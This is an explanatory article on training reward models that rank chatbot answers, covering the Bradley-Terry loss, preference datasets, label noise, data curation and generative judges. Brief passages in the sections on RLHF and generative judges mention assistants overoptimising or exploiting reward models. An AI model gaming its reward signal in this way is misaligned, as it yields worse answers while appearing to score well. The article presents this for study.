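# Training reward models to rank answers with transformer sequence classifiers

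## What a ranking reward model does

A ranking reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Its developers train it on human comparisons so that the answers people prefer get higher scores. They then use the scores to train chat assistants, or to pick the best of several answers that an assistant has drafted. The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but it has a small output layer that turns the whole text into a score instead of generating text as a chatbot does. Programmers call this arrangement a sequence classifier because the same software sorts texts into categories such as spam and not spam, although a reward model has one output and no categories.

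Take the prompt "Explain nuclear fusion like I am five", the worked example in OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the documentation page of an openly released model. Suppose an assistant has drafted four answers, and a reward model gives them these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A. Tiny bits inside the Sun bump together, stick, and give off light and warmth. | 2.1 |
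| B. Light nuclei combine into a heavier nucleus and release binding energy. | 0.9 |
| C. Big atoms break into small ones, and that makes heat. (This is fission.) | −0.6 |
| D. Sorry, I can't help with that. | −1.4 |

The model scores each answer separately. Its input for answer A is the prompt plus answer A, without the other three answers, so A would score 2.1 even if it were the only answer. The ranking comes from sorting the four scores afterward.

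Only the differences between the scores are meaningful. The usual training method, the Bradley-Terry loss, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other, so adding ten to all four scores would change nothing. A score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and an answer that scores 2.1 here may not be as good as one that scores 2.1 on a question about tax law.

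### Inside the model

A tokenizer first splits the prompt and the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The backbone, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, then computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token that reflects the token's meaning in context. The scoring head takes one of these vectors, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant to get the score. In symbols, r = w · h + b, where r is the score, w the weights, h the vector and b the constant. Because the head does only this calculation, h must already contain almost all the information that separates a good answer from a bad one.

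The backbone can be an encoder, such as DeBERTa or ELECTRA, or a decoder, such as Llama or Qwen. In an encoder, each token's vector can depend on the tokens to its left and right, and the head usually takes the vector of a special token at the start. In a decoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the head takes the last token's vector, the only one that can depend on the whole text. Chatbots are decoders, so a team that already has one can turn a copy of it into a reward model by swapping the output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide to fast decision models, gives backbone sizes from about 300 million parameters for the small encoders to 70 billion for the largest decoders.

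Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing to train the pretrained network on a much smaller, more specific dataset of preference pairs. Each pair contains one prompt and two answers, with a mark on the answer that a person preferred. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI's 2021 project on a language model that searched the web and answered questions with references, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained their final reward models on around 16,000 comparisons. That is too few to teach a network English, but the backbone has already learned it in pretraining. Some teams don't fine-tune the backbone at all. For *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze a language model and trained only small networks on its vectors.

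Developers test a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. Nakano and colleagues set aside about 5,500 of their comparisons for this. The natural measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would average 50%. Suppose a person ranks the four fusion answers A, B, D, C, because a refusal at least teaches the child nothing false. The model above orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and reverses C and D, so its ranking accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

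### What people do with the scores

Best-of-N selection is the most direct use of a ranking reward model. The assistant generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The assistant needs no further training for this. Nakano and colleagues did this with 4, 16 and 64 answers. People preferred the best-of-64 answers from their largest model to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

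Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the score earlier, while the assistant is being trained. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because pushing the score too far can stop improving the answers or even make them worse (overoptimisation). In WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped less than selection did: people preferred the reinforcement-trained model to its starting point 58% of the time. The method is still in use. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 participants, trained a reward model on them, and used it to score eight candidate explanations for each text during reinforcement learning.

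Developers also use these models to filter training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate candidate answers, score them, and fine-tune the assistant on the ones that pass. Keeping the top answer for each prompt is safe because it compares scores only within a prompt. A single cut-off across all prompts is less reliable because the scores have no fixed zero point. The filter in *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps question-answer pairs that score at least 4 on a five-point scale, but its grader is a 3.8-billion-parameter judge model with a written description of the scale, which a Bradley-Terry model lacks.

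Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that will handle it well. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, from the prompt alone, the average score a given language model would earn. This worked fairly well, although it wasn't guaranteed to, because training leaves the reward model free to add any constant to all the scores for a prompt. With OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model as the scorer, a linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in average score, depending on the language model. Their router beat a baseline that sent each category of prompt to the model with the best average in that category.

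### Why cost depends on when the model runs

The model scores an answer in one pass through the network. Roitman estimates that this takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its decision. These figures are rough and vary with hardware, text length and batching.

Whether the difference in speed matters depends on how many scores are needed. A training run with 31,000 prompts (OpenAI's number for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT) and eight answers per prompt needs 248,000 scores. Computed one at a time, these take about three and a half hours of machine time at 50 milliseconds each, or just under six days at two seconds each. A well-funded laboratory can accept six days because it doesn't need the reward model after training. A service that answers a million requests a day with best-of-16 selection needs 16 million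 scores every day for as long as it runs. That keeps about nine machines permanently busy at 50 milliseconds per score, or about 370 at two seconds. Users also have to wait for the scoring before they get a reply, whereas no user is waiting during training.

A large, slow scorer can be practical in training but impractical in a live service. Hasanaliyev and colleagues therefore ran the reward models for their router beforehand, on 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, or 640,000 answers in all. At request time, the router only has to turn the prompt into a vector and apply the linear predictor. They also describe an alternative, a cascade, which tries one language model after another until a scoring model accepts the answer, so the scorer has to run on every request.

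Training can also require a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning runs are much larger than they were at the time of InstructGPT, and *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, identifies computing rewards with text-generating graders as a primary bottleneck on throughput.

### Where the method came from

The idea predates chat assistants. Lambert recounts that in 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of a program learning to play Atari games. They trained a reward predictor on these choices while the program learned to maximise the predicted reward, so nobody had to write down what good play was. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summaries in 2020. Nakano and colleagues adopted Stiennon and colleagues' interpretation of the score, in which the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a person prefers one answer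 to the other.

InstructGPT applied the method more generally in 2022. OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had trained the model with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

OpenAI's reward models were large and private, but the open-source project OpenAssistant released three small ones that anyone could download and run in a few lines of code. One was built on ELECTRA and two on DeBERTa, and their training data included the WebGPT and summarisation comparisons. OpenAssistant suggested using them to evaluate question-answering models and to supply the reward in RLHF. Hasanaliyev and colleagues were still using a later version of the larger DeBERTa model in 2026.

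### Classifiers and generative judges

Another way to grade answers automatically is to use a generative judge, or generative reward model. This is a language model that receives the prompt, one or more answers and some instructions, and writes its verdict as text, often after a page of reasoning. The instructions may include a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular task. The verdict might be a letter for the better answer or a mark out of ten.

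A judge that writes out its reasoning can work through a proof before marking it, and people can inspect its reasons, but it is slower than a classifier. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), generating hundreds of reasoning tokens takes orders of magnitude more computation than producing a single score. Comparing answers in pairs adds to the work because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of answers. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA had a 235-billion-parameter judge compare every pair of answers to each prompt. With eight answers, this method would need 28 written judgments, while a classifier would need eight scores.

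Developers of large general-purpose assistants have largely switched to generative judges despite that drawback. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models for tasks that no program can check. Instead, the model being trained grades the answers itself using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging alongside its other abilities. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA says it switched because generative judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so are harder to game. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also describes a generative judge, which compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a combination of fixed rules, generative judges and outcome reward models. It describes the outcome models as efficient and steady but easier for the assistant to exploit.

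Classifiers are still used where the task is narrow, the budget is small or the volume is high. The explanation study above is one example. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) is another, and it builds Bradley-Terry models on backbones of only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

Whether classifiers or generative judges rank answers better is less settled than the laboratories' choices suggest. According to Lambert, generative judges still score below existing reward models on the standard tests. The scores that Wu and colleagues collected support this on RewardBench, the oldest of those tests, where the best classifier gets 95.1 and the best judge 93.9. But on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for bias towards style, their own 8-billion-parameter judge gets 88.2 and the best classifier 82.6. Classifiers tend to do better on RM-Bench's easy cases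 and judges on its hard ones. *RRC* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, between a classifier and a judge trained on the same pairs from the same 3-billion-parameter backbone. The judge ranked answers significantly better, but the classifier suited reinforcement learning better because its output is already a graded score, while a judge's preference must first be converted.

A larger judge does not always rank answers better than a small classifier. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a classifier with 8 billion parameters ordered 69.97% of pairs correctly and a judge with 235 billion ordered 69.77%. The classifier's rankings were also far more consistent (57.95% against 16.34%). This is a strong argument for using the small model in a service that has to score every request.

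Some systems write out reasoning only for uncertain cases. Wu and colleagues trained one model to give an instant verdict and then reason in writing only when its confidence in that verdict is low. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 84.2 when it reasoned every time, and used 22.5% fewer tokens. An earlier system in their comparison uses an ordinary reward model and sends only the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

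## Preparing the comparisons and the held-out pairs

Training this kind of classifier requires preference pairs. To collect them, a team usually generates two or more answers to each prompt with language models and asks people which answers they prefer. It then converts the replies into pairs, decides how to handle ties, removes duplicates and holds out some prompts for testing. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later because they tend to affect both the training pairs and the held-out pairs, and some even raise the test score.

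### Collecting the comparisons

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked annotators to read two answers with their references, rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how much support each claim had, and give an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each comparison took about ten minutes. The researchers used only the overall verdict in training and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Five of the project's 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the reward model largely learned those five people's preferences.

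OpenAI's older summary comparisons cover a narrower task. Contractors read two summaries of a Reddit post and rated their confidence that one was better on a nine-point scale. Usually only one person judged each pair. Roughly two-thirds of the posts are about relationships.

Crowdworkers produced Anthropic's helpful-harmless data by conversing with a model and choosing the more helpful and honest of two responses, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they were red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), they chose the more harmful response, so anyone who wants a "harmless" label has to reverse those choices. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists 321,600 samples in the dataset, probably 160,800 training pairs counted twice. A copy on the data-sharing site Baselight has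 another 8,552 pairs for testing.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller dataset with more labels per pair. NVIDIA had three to five annotators from the vendor Scale AI judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, to discourage noncommittal answers, but annotators could reject both responses as invalid. The team then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. It dropped pairs on which even those three labels were more than two points apart. With labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the team would drop the pair. It also dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1.

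| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 21,548 collected, 19,578 released | 56 contractors | Five-point scale with ties |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | About 65,000 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Nine-point confidence scale |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | About 161,000 for training, 8,552 for testing | Crowdworkers | One response chosen |
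| HelpSteer2-Preference | 6,766 for training, 352 for validation | Three to five per pair, from Scale AI | Direction and three levels of strength, no ties |

People labelled all four datasets, although language models wrote most of the answers. Language models also labelled many newer public datasets, which is cheaper but passes on the labelling model's habits.

### Turning a ranking into pairs

A team can also show an annotator K answers at once and ask for a ranking, which yields K(K−1)/2 pairs. Ranking the four fusion answers A, B, D, C gives six pairs: A over B, A over D, A over C, B over D, B over C, and D over C. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI asked for rankings in the InstructGPT project to collect comparisons faster.

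The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If A beats B and B beats D, then "A over D" adds nothing new. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. An annotator who overlooks a factual mistake in one of the nine answers can also mislabel as many as eight pairs.

OpenAI found that if it shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When a prompt has K answers, each answer appears in K−1 pairs, so with nine answers the model trains on each one eight times in a single pass. The team then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch, so they produce a single update. This improved validation accuracy a lot. It also saved computation, because the model processes each of the nine answers once instead of eight times. Lambert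 points out that the loss also needs to be averaged within each prompt, because otherwise a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on human judgments of scientific hypotheses and left out any pair that other pairs already implied. With those pairs included, accuracy was near 90% in training and below 60% in testing.

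The other common design, according to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), is to label a single pair per prompt. The better choice depends partly on how annotators spend their time. Reading and ranking nine answers to one prompt gives 36 overlapping pairs, whereas reading about as many answers, two for each of four prompts, gives four independent pairs. Rankings seem better when answers are long and prompts are scarce, and single pairs when the reward model must handle many kinds of prompt.

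### Ties and strength of preference

Annotators often find two answers equally good. A team can forbid ties, throw them away or train on them. Nakano and colleagues trained on them, with a "soft" label of 50%. To see how this works, let d be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let z be the target probability that people prefer the first answer. The loss is

loss = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d),

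where σ is the logistic function. With z = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With z = 0.5 the loss is lowest at d = 0, so a tie pulls the two scores together. A label of "slightly better" might get z = 0.75, which puts the lowest point at d = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggested telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. They tested finer labels on backbones of one and two billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% when ties were available and 81.0% with five levels. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset barely changed (93.3% to 93.7%). A larger reward model generated all these labels, so they were unbiased by construction. Real annotators may use the middle of a scale less consistently.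 When the researchers varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size, the effects on RewardBench were small and went in both directions. Ties that a team has already collected are probably worth keeping, but this is weak evidence for setting out to collect them.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using preference strength in the loss, with m = 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), pushes the chosen answer's lead, d, towards at least m. The scaled loss, −m log σ(d), has the same effect as showing the pair m times. With a 70-billion-parameter backbone, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5 on RewardBench and the scaled loss reached 92.7. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

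*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that strength labels can also be wrong by degrees, whereas the only possible error in a two-way label is marking the wrong answer as better.

### Removing duplicates and splitting by prompt

The safest order is to remove duplicates, split the prompts into training and held-out groups, and then form the pairs. Forming the pairs first and splitting them at random leaks information between the groups, because pairs from the same ranking end up in both. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs. If 20% of pairs are held out, the chance that a held-out pair's five siblings are all held out too is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so nearly every held-out pair has a sibling in training. If "A over B" and "B over D" are in the training set, a model that has memorised scores for those answers will get "A over D" right without understanding the subject.

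Splitting by prompt prevents leakage between the training and held-out sets only if the data has no near-duplicate prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and then split the data by user. Splitting by user is stricter than splitting by prompt because people tend to ask variations on the same question.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned tens of millions of pairs from many sources. They treated two records as duplicates if the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer all matched. If two datasets contain the same pair with opposite labels, this rule keeps both records. Grouping by prompt at least keeps them on the same side of the split. The team also removed pairs that shared a run of 13 or more words with a prompt from any of its test benchmarks. About 23%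 of the flagged samples were false alarms.

Even a clean split by prompt usually leaves the same annotators in both the training and held-out sets. Held-out accuracy then measures how well the model predicts those particular people's judgments, which matters in a project where five contractors supply half the data.

### How wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Held-out labels contain errors, and these put a ceiling on ranking accuracy. Suppose the model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and the label is right with probability q, independently of the model. The model matches the label when both are right, which has probability aq, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). So

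measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

When q = 0.75, a model with a true accuracy of a = 0.9 has a measured accuracy of 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and a perfect model would get 0.75. Noise also shrinks the differences between models, because measured accuracy changes by only 2q − 1 for each unit of true accuracy. At q = 0.75, a ten-point improvement in true accuracy raises measured accuracy by five points.

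We can't observe q directly, but we can estimate it from how often annotators agree. If two annotators are each right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. An agreement rate of 73% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A perfect model would therefore score about 84%, so a reward model's score can exceed the agreement rate without anything being wrong.

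The last column below applies this formula to published rates, including those in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which separated helpfulness judgments from safety judgments.

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one label |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, annotators who labelled the training data | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of annotators | 77.3% | 87% |
| WebGPT, annotators with each other | 73% | 84% |
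| OpenAI's summaries, annotators with each other | 72% | 83% |
| Anthropic, crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% | 75% |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 81% |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | 66.53% | 79% |
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | 61.65% | 74% |

The formula is crude, but it roughly matches one result from OpenAI's summary project. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and the formula predicts 78%.

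The weakest assumption is that the model's errors are independent of the label errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that label errors concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts, which are presumably hard for the model too. Suppose the model and the labels are always right on half the pairs, while on the other half the labels are coin flips and the model is right 80% of the time. The model's average accuracy is still a = 0.9 and the labels' is still q = 0.75, but measured accuracy is now 0.75 instead of the 0.70 expected under independence. A perfect model would also score 0.75, so accuracy on this test set couldn't distinguish the two models.

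The same work estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong, along with 48% in SHP, another large human-labelled dataset, and under 4% in the original HelpSteer. The agreement rate for Anthropic's data implies a much lower error rate of about 25%, so such estimates are best treated as rough.

One response is to delete the doubtful pairs. Wang and colleagues did this and raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, measured by a weighted kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise is automatic, since they removed the pairs on which people disagreed, and a held-out set cleaned this way is easier than the raw one. Deleting pairs can also hurt training. In the summary project, OpenAI found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

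### Surface cues that give the label away

A reward model's accuracy can also be suspiciously high. OpenAssistant trained its three classifiers partly on a synthetic dataset and reported validation accuracies of 99.85%, 99.94% and 99.85% on it, but the same models scored only 59% to 72% on the two human-labelled datasets. Its documentation suggests that the chosen and rejected synthetic answers differ in some surface pattern that makes them trivial to tell apart. By the noise formula, a model can score 99.9% only if the labels are almost never wrong, and human preference labels are not that reliable.

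Patterns that reveal the labels can easily get into the data by accident. If a strong language model wrote every chosen answer and a weak one wrote every rejected answer, the classifier only has to recognise the writer, perhaps from a stock opening phrase or a habit of using bullet points. Splitting the data by prompt doesn't help, because the same pattern appears in both the training and held-out pairs. A quick test is to train a classifier on the answers without their prompts. If it does nearly as well as the full model, the answers contain patterns that reveal the labels.

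Length is the most familiar cue. Annotators in the summary project tended to favour longer summaries, and OpenAI measured the effect with a small logistic regression that modelled the log-odds of preferring summary A to summary B as a difference in quality between their sources plus a constant times log(length of A / length of B). With the length term set to zero, the advantage of OpenAI's models over the human-written summaries shrank but didn't disappear. The preference for length is partly legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. A sensible minimum is to report how often the longer answer wins in the held-out pairs, because a rule that always picks the longer answer would achieve that accuracy.

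Some well-known reward models seem to have learned to reward style. On RM-Bench, an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ordered 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly. On the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, it ordered only 42.1% correctly, which is below chance.

The order of the answers can also affect which one annotators prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favour what they read last. A model that encodes both answers together can learn to use this pattern unless the team shuffles the order, but a classifier that scores each answer separately can't, because its input doesn't include the order.

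### How Skywork-Reward-V2 curated 40 million pairs

The most detailed public account of cleaning preference data at scale is Liu, Zeng and colleagues' work on Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these contained prompts or answers written by language models. The procedure went as follows:

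1. Language models described each pair in the first-stage pool: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and how to judge it.
2. Human annotators checked a seed set against these descriptions. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final judgment was theirs. The team called the human-verified labels gold and the labels from language models silver.
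3. The team trained a Bradley-Terry model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair, it then looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool. It fetched eight if the model had ordered the gold pair wrongly, and otherwise 8(1 − p) rounded up, where p was the model's probability for the correct choice. That means four new pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. People labelled more gold pairs. The team went through steps 3 and 4 eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
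5. For the tens of millions that remained, the team trained a second reward model on gold labels alone. A pair survived if its original label agreed with this gold model and also with either the best model from step 3 or the language-model judges. No human looked at these pairs.

This left 26 million pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and with 92% of those they had reversed. With an older public reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

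The team then tested quality against quantity on an early version with 16 million pairs. The scores below are averages over several reward-model benchmarks, for models trained on everything collected up to that point:

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
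| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

After this, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs produced a model that did not beat even the seed model. With curation, 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the total) were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The team also trained a model on each of the popular public datasets and one on all of them together. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9, slightly below the best single-dataset model at 69.4.

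Human labels are not automatically better than machine labels, but they seem to help when annotators check the answers. In a smaller experiment on the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the seed model by 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the subsets of data they worked on. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the written descriptions, and 3.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. A model trained on a public dataset of 100,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, averaged only 61.7, although it did comparatively well (69.4) on a test drawn from the same site. Checking is slow: fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 labels, at 10 to 70 cents each.

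Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the resources to ablate individual components only in the first round, and they never verified why reversing the rejected labels helped. Their annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The team acknowledges that this may lose minority preferences, and a benchmark with one right answer per question wouldn't reveal the loss.

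## Building and training the classifier

Training repeats one procedure many thousands of times. The program scores the chosen and rejected answers in a pair with the same network, subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the difference. For the pair "A over B" from the fusion example, this means raising A's score relative to B's.

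### From text to score

The program first joins the prompt and answer A into one text. A post-trained decoder already has a chat template for this: a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and an end marker. Encoders usually take a start token, the prompt, a separator and the answer. The program then joins the prompt and answer B into a second text with the same layout.

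The tokenizer turns each text into a list of token IDs. A GPU processes texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must be the same length, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It also returns a mask with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. The backbone then computes a vector for each token, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B.

The scoring head takes a single vector, so the program has to choose one token's vector or combine several, a step called pooling. The common options are the first token's vector, the last non-padding token's vector, and the mean of all non-padding tokens' vectors. Encoders usually use the first token and decoders the last.

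*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested adding a trainable start token to Llama 3.2 3B and classifying texts from that token's vector. The classifier did barely better than chance on one dataset and collapsed on the other, as one would expect, because a decoder's start token can't attend to the text after it. Using the last token's vector or the mean of the token vectors worked. On a task with five categories, the last token got an F1 score of 0.853 and the mean got 0.864, where 1 is perfect. With fourteen categories, the last token got 0.866 and the mean got 0.851.

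Those were ordinary classification tasks, and the mean looks riskier for reward models. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) compares the two options in best-of-N selection, using Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts that invite harmful replies. On the Salad-Bench prompt set, one automatic grader rated 35.2% of answers unsafe without selection. Selecting with the last token cut this to 17.7%, while selecting with the mean raised it to 43.4%. The last token did better in seven of the eight comparisons (four prompt sets with two graders each). The researchers suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information, but they didn't test this.

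*AdaJudge* (2026) argues against relying on any single pooling method, because a proof may depend on its final line, while style is spread over the whole answer. It computes one score from the last token, one from the mean of all tokens, and one from a learned weighted average, and a small network mixes the three according to the prompt. For a first decoder model, the last non-padding token is the sensible default.

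In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
score(prompt, answer):
    text         = layout(prompt, answer)
    tokens, mask = tokenize(text)
    H            = backbone(tokens, mask)      # one vector per token
    if encoder:  h = H[first position]
    if decoder:  h = H[last position where mask = 1]
    return w · h + b

for each batch of (prompt, chosen, rejected):
    d    = score(prompt, chosen) - score(prompt, rejected)
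    loss = mean of log(1 + exp(-d))
    change backbone, w and b to reduce loss
```

With Llama 3.1 8B, the head has only 4,097 parameters, compared with eight billion in the backbone. Some teams use a slightly larger head. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a two-layer network whose weights start as random numbers close to zero. A head like that gives nearly the same score to every answer at first, so the loss should start near log 2, or 0.69. A very different starting value is a sign that something is wrong.

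### The Bradley-Terry loss

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each competitor i a strength pᵢ above zero, and the probability that i beats j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). For a reward model, the competitors are answers to the same prompt. A network's output can be negative, so we write each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

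P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the labels is the product of σ(d) over the pairs, where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. The loss for one pair is therefore

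L = −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Programs should call a library's log-sigmoid function instead of computing σ(d) and then its logarithm, because σ(d) rounds to zero when d is very negative and the logarithm of zero is infinite.

The derivative of L with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). One minus σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so each pair changes the weights in proportion to how wrong the model was about it. For the network's weights θ, the gradient is

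∇L = −(1 − σ(d)) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)).

Each training step moves the weights against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. In the linear head, w moves in the direction of h(chosen) − h(rejected), so its components increase for features that are larger in the chosen answer. The constant b cancels in d, so training on the Bradley-Terry loss alone never changes it.

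Suppose that early in training the model scores A at 1.2, B at 0.4, C at −0.6 and D at −1.4. The annotator ranked A above B and D above C.

| | A over B | D over C |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen score | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Rejected score | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Difference d | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probability of the observed choice | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Size of the gradient, 1 − σ(d) | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The misranked pair has more than twice the gradient of the correctly ranked one (0.69 / 0.31 = 2.2), and the ratio grows with the size of the difference. At d = 5 the gradient is 0.007, and at d = −5 it is 0.993. When the labels are right, this makes training efficient because it concentrates updates on pairs the model hasn't yet learned. But it also amplifies labeling mistakes. If the model correctly scores one answer five points higher and the annotator clicked the other by mistake, the pair's gradient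 is about 150 times as large as it would be with the right label.

The formula also makes assumptions about annotators, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out. Every answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives it with some error. If the difference between the errors on two answers follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model instead.

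Sun and colleagues also explain how the method can work with so few comparisons. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average, which is plenty for estimating its strength. In a preference dataset, an answer often appears in only one comparison, which isn't enough on its own to estimate the answer's strength. A reward model learns a single function from vectors to scores, so what it learns from one pair also applies to similar answers. They prove that, given enough comparisons and a true score that varies smoothly with the vectors, the learned scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant.

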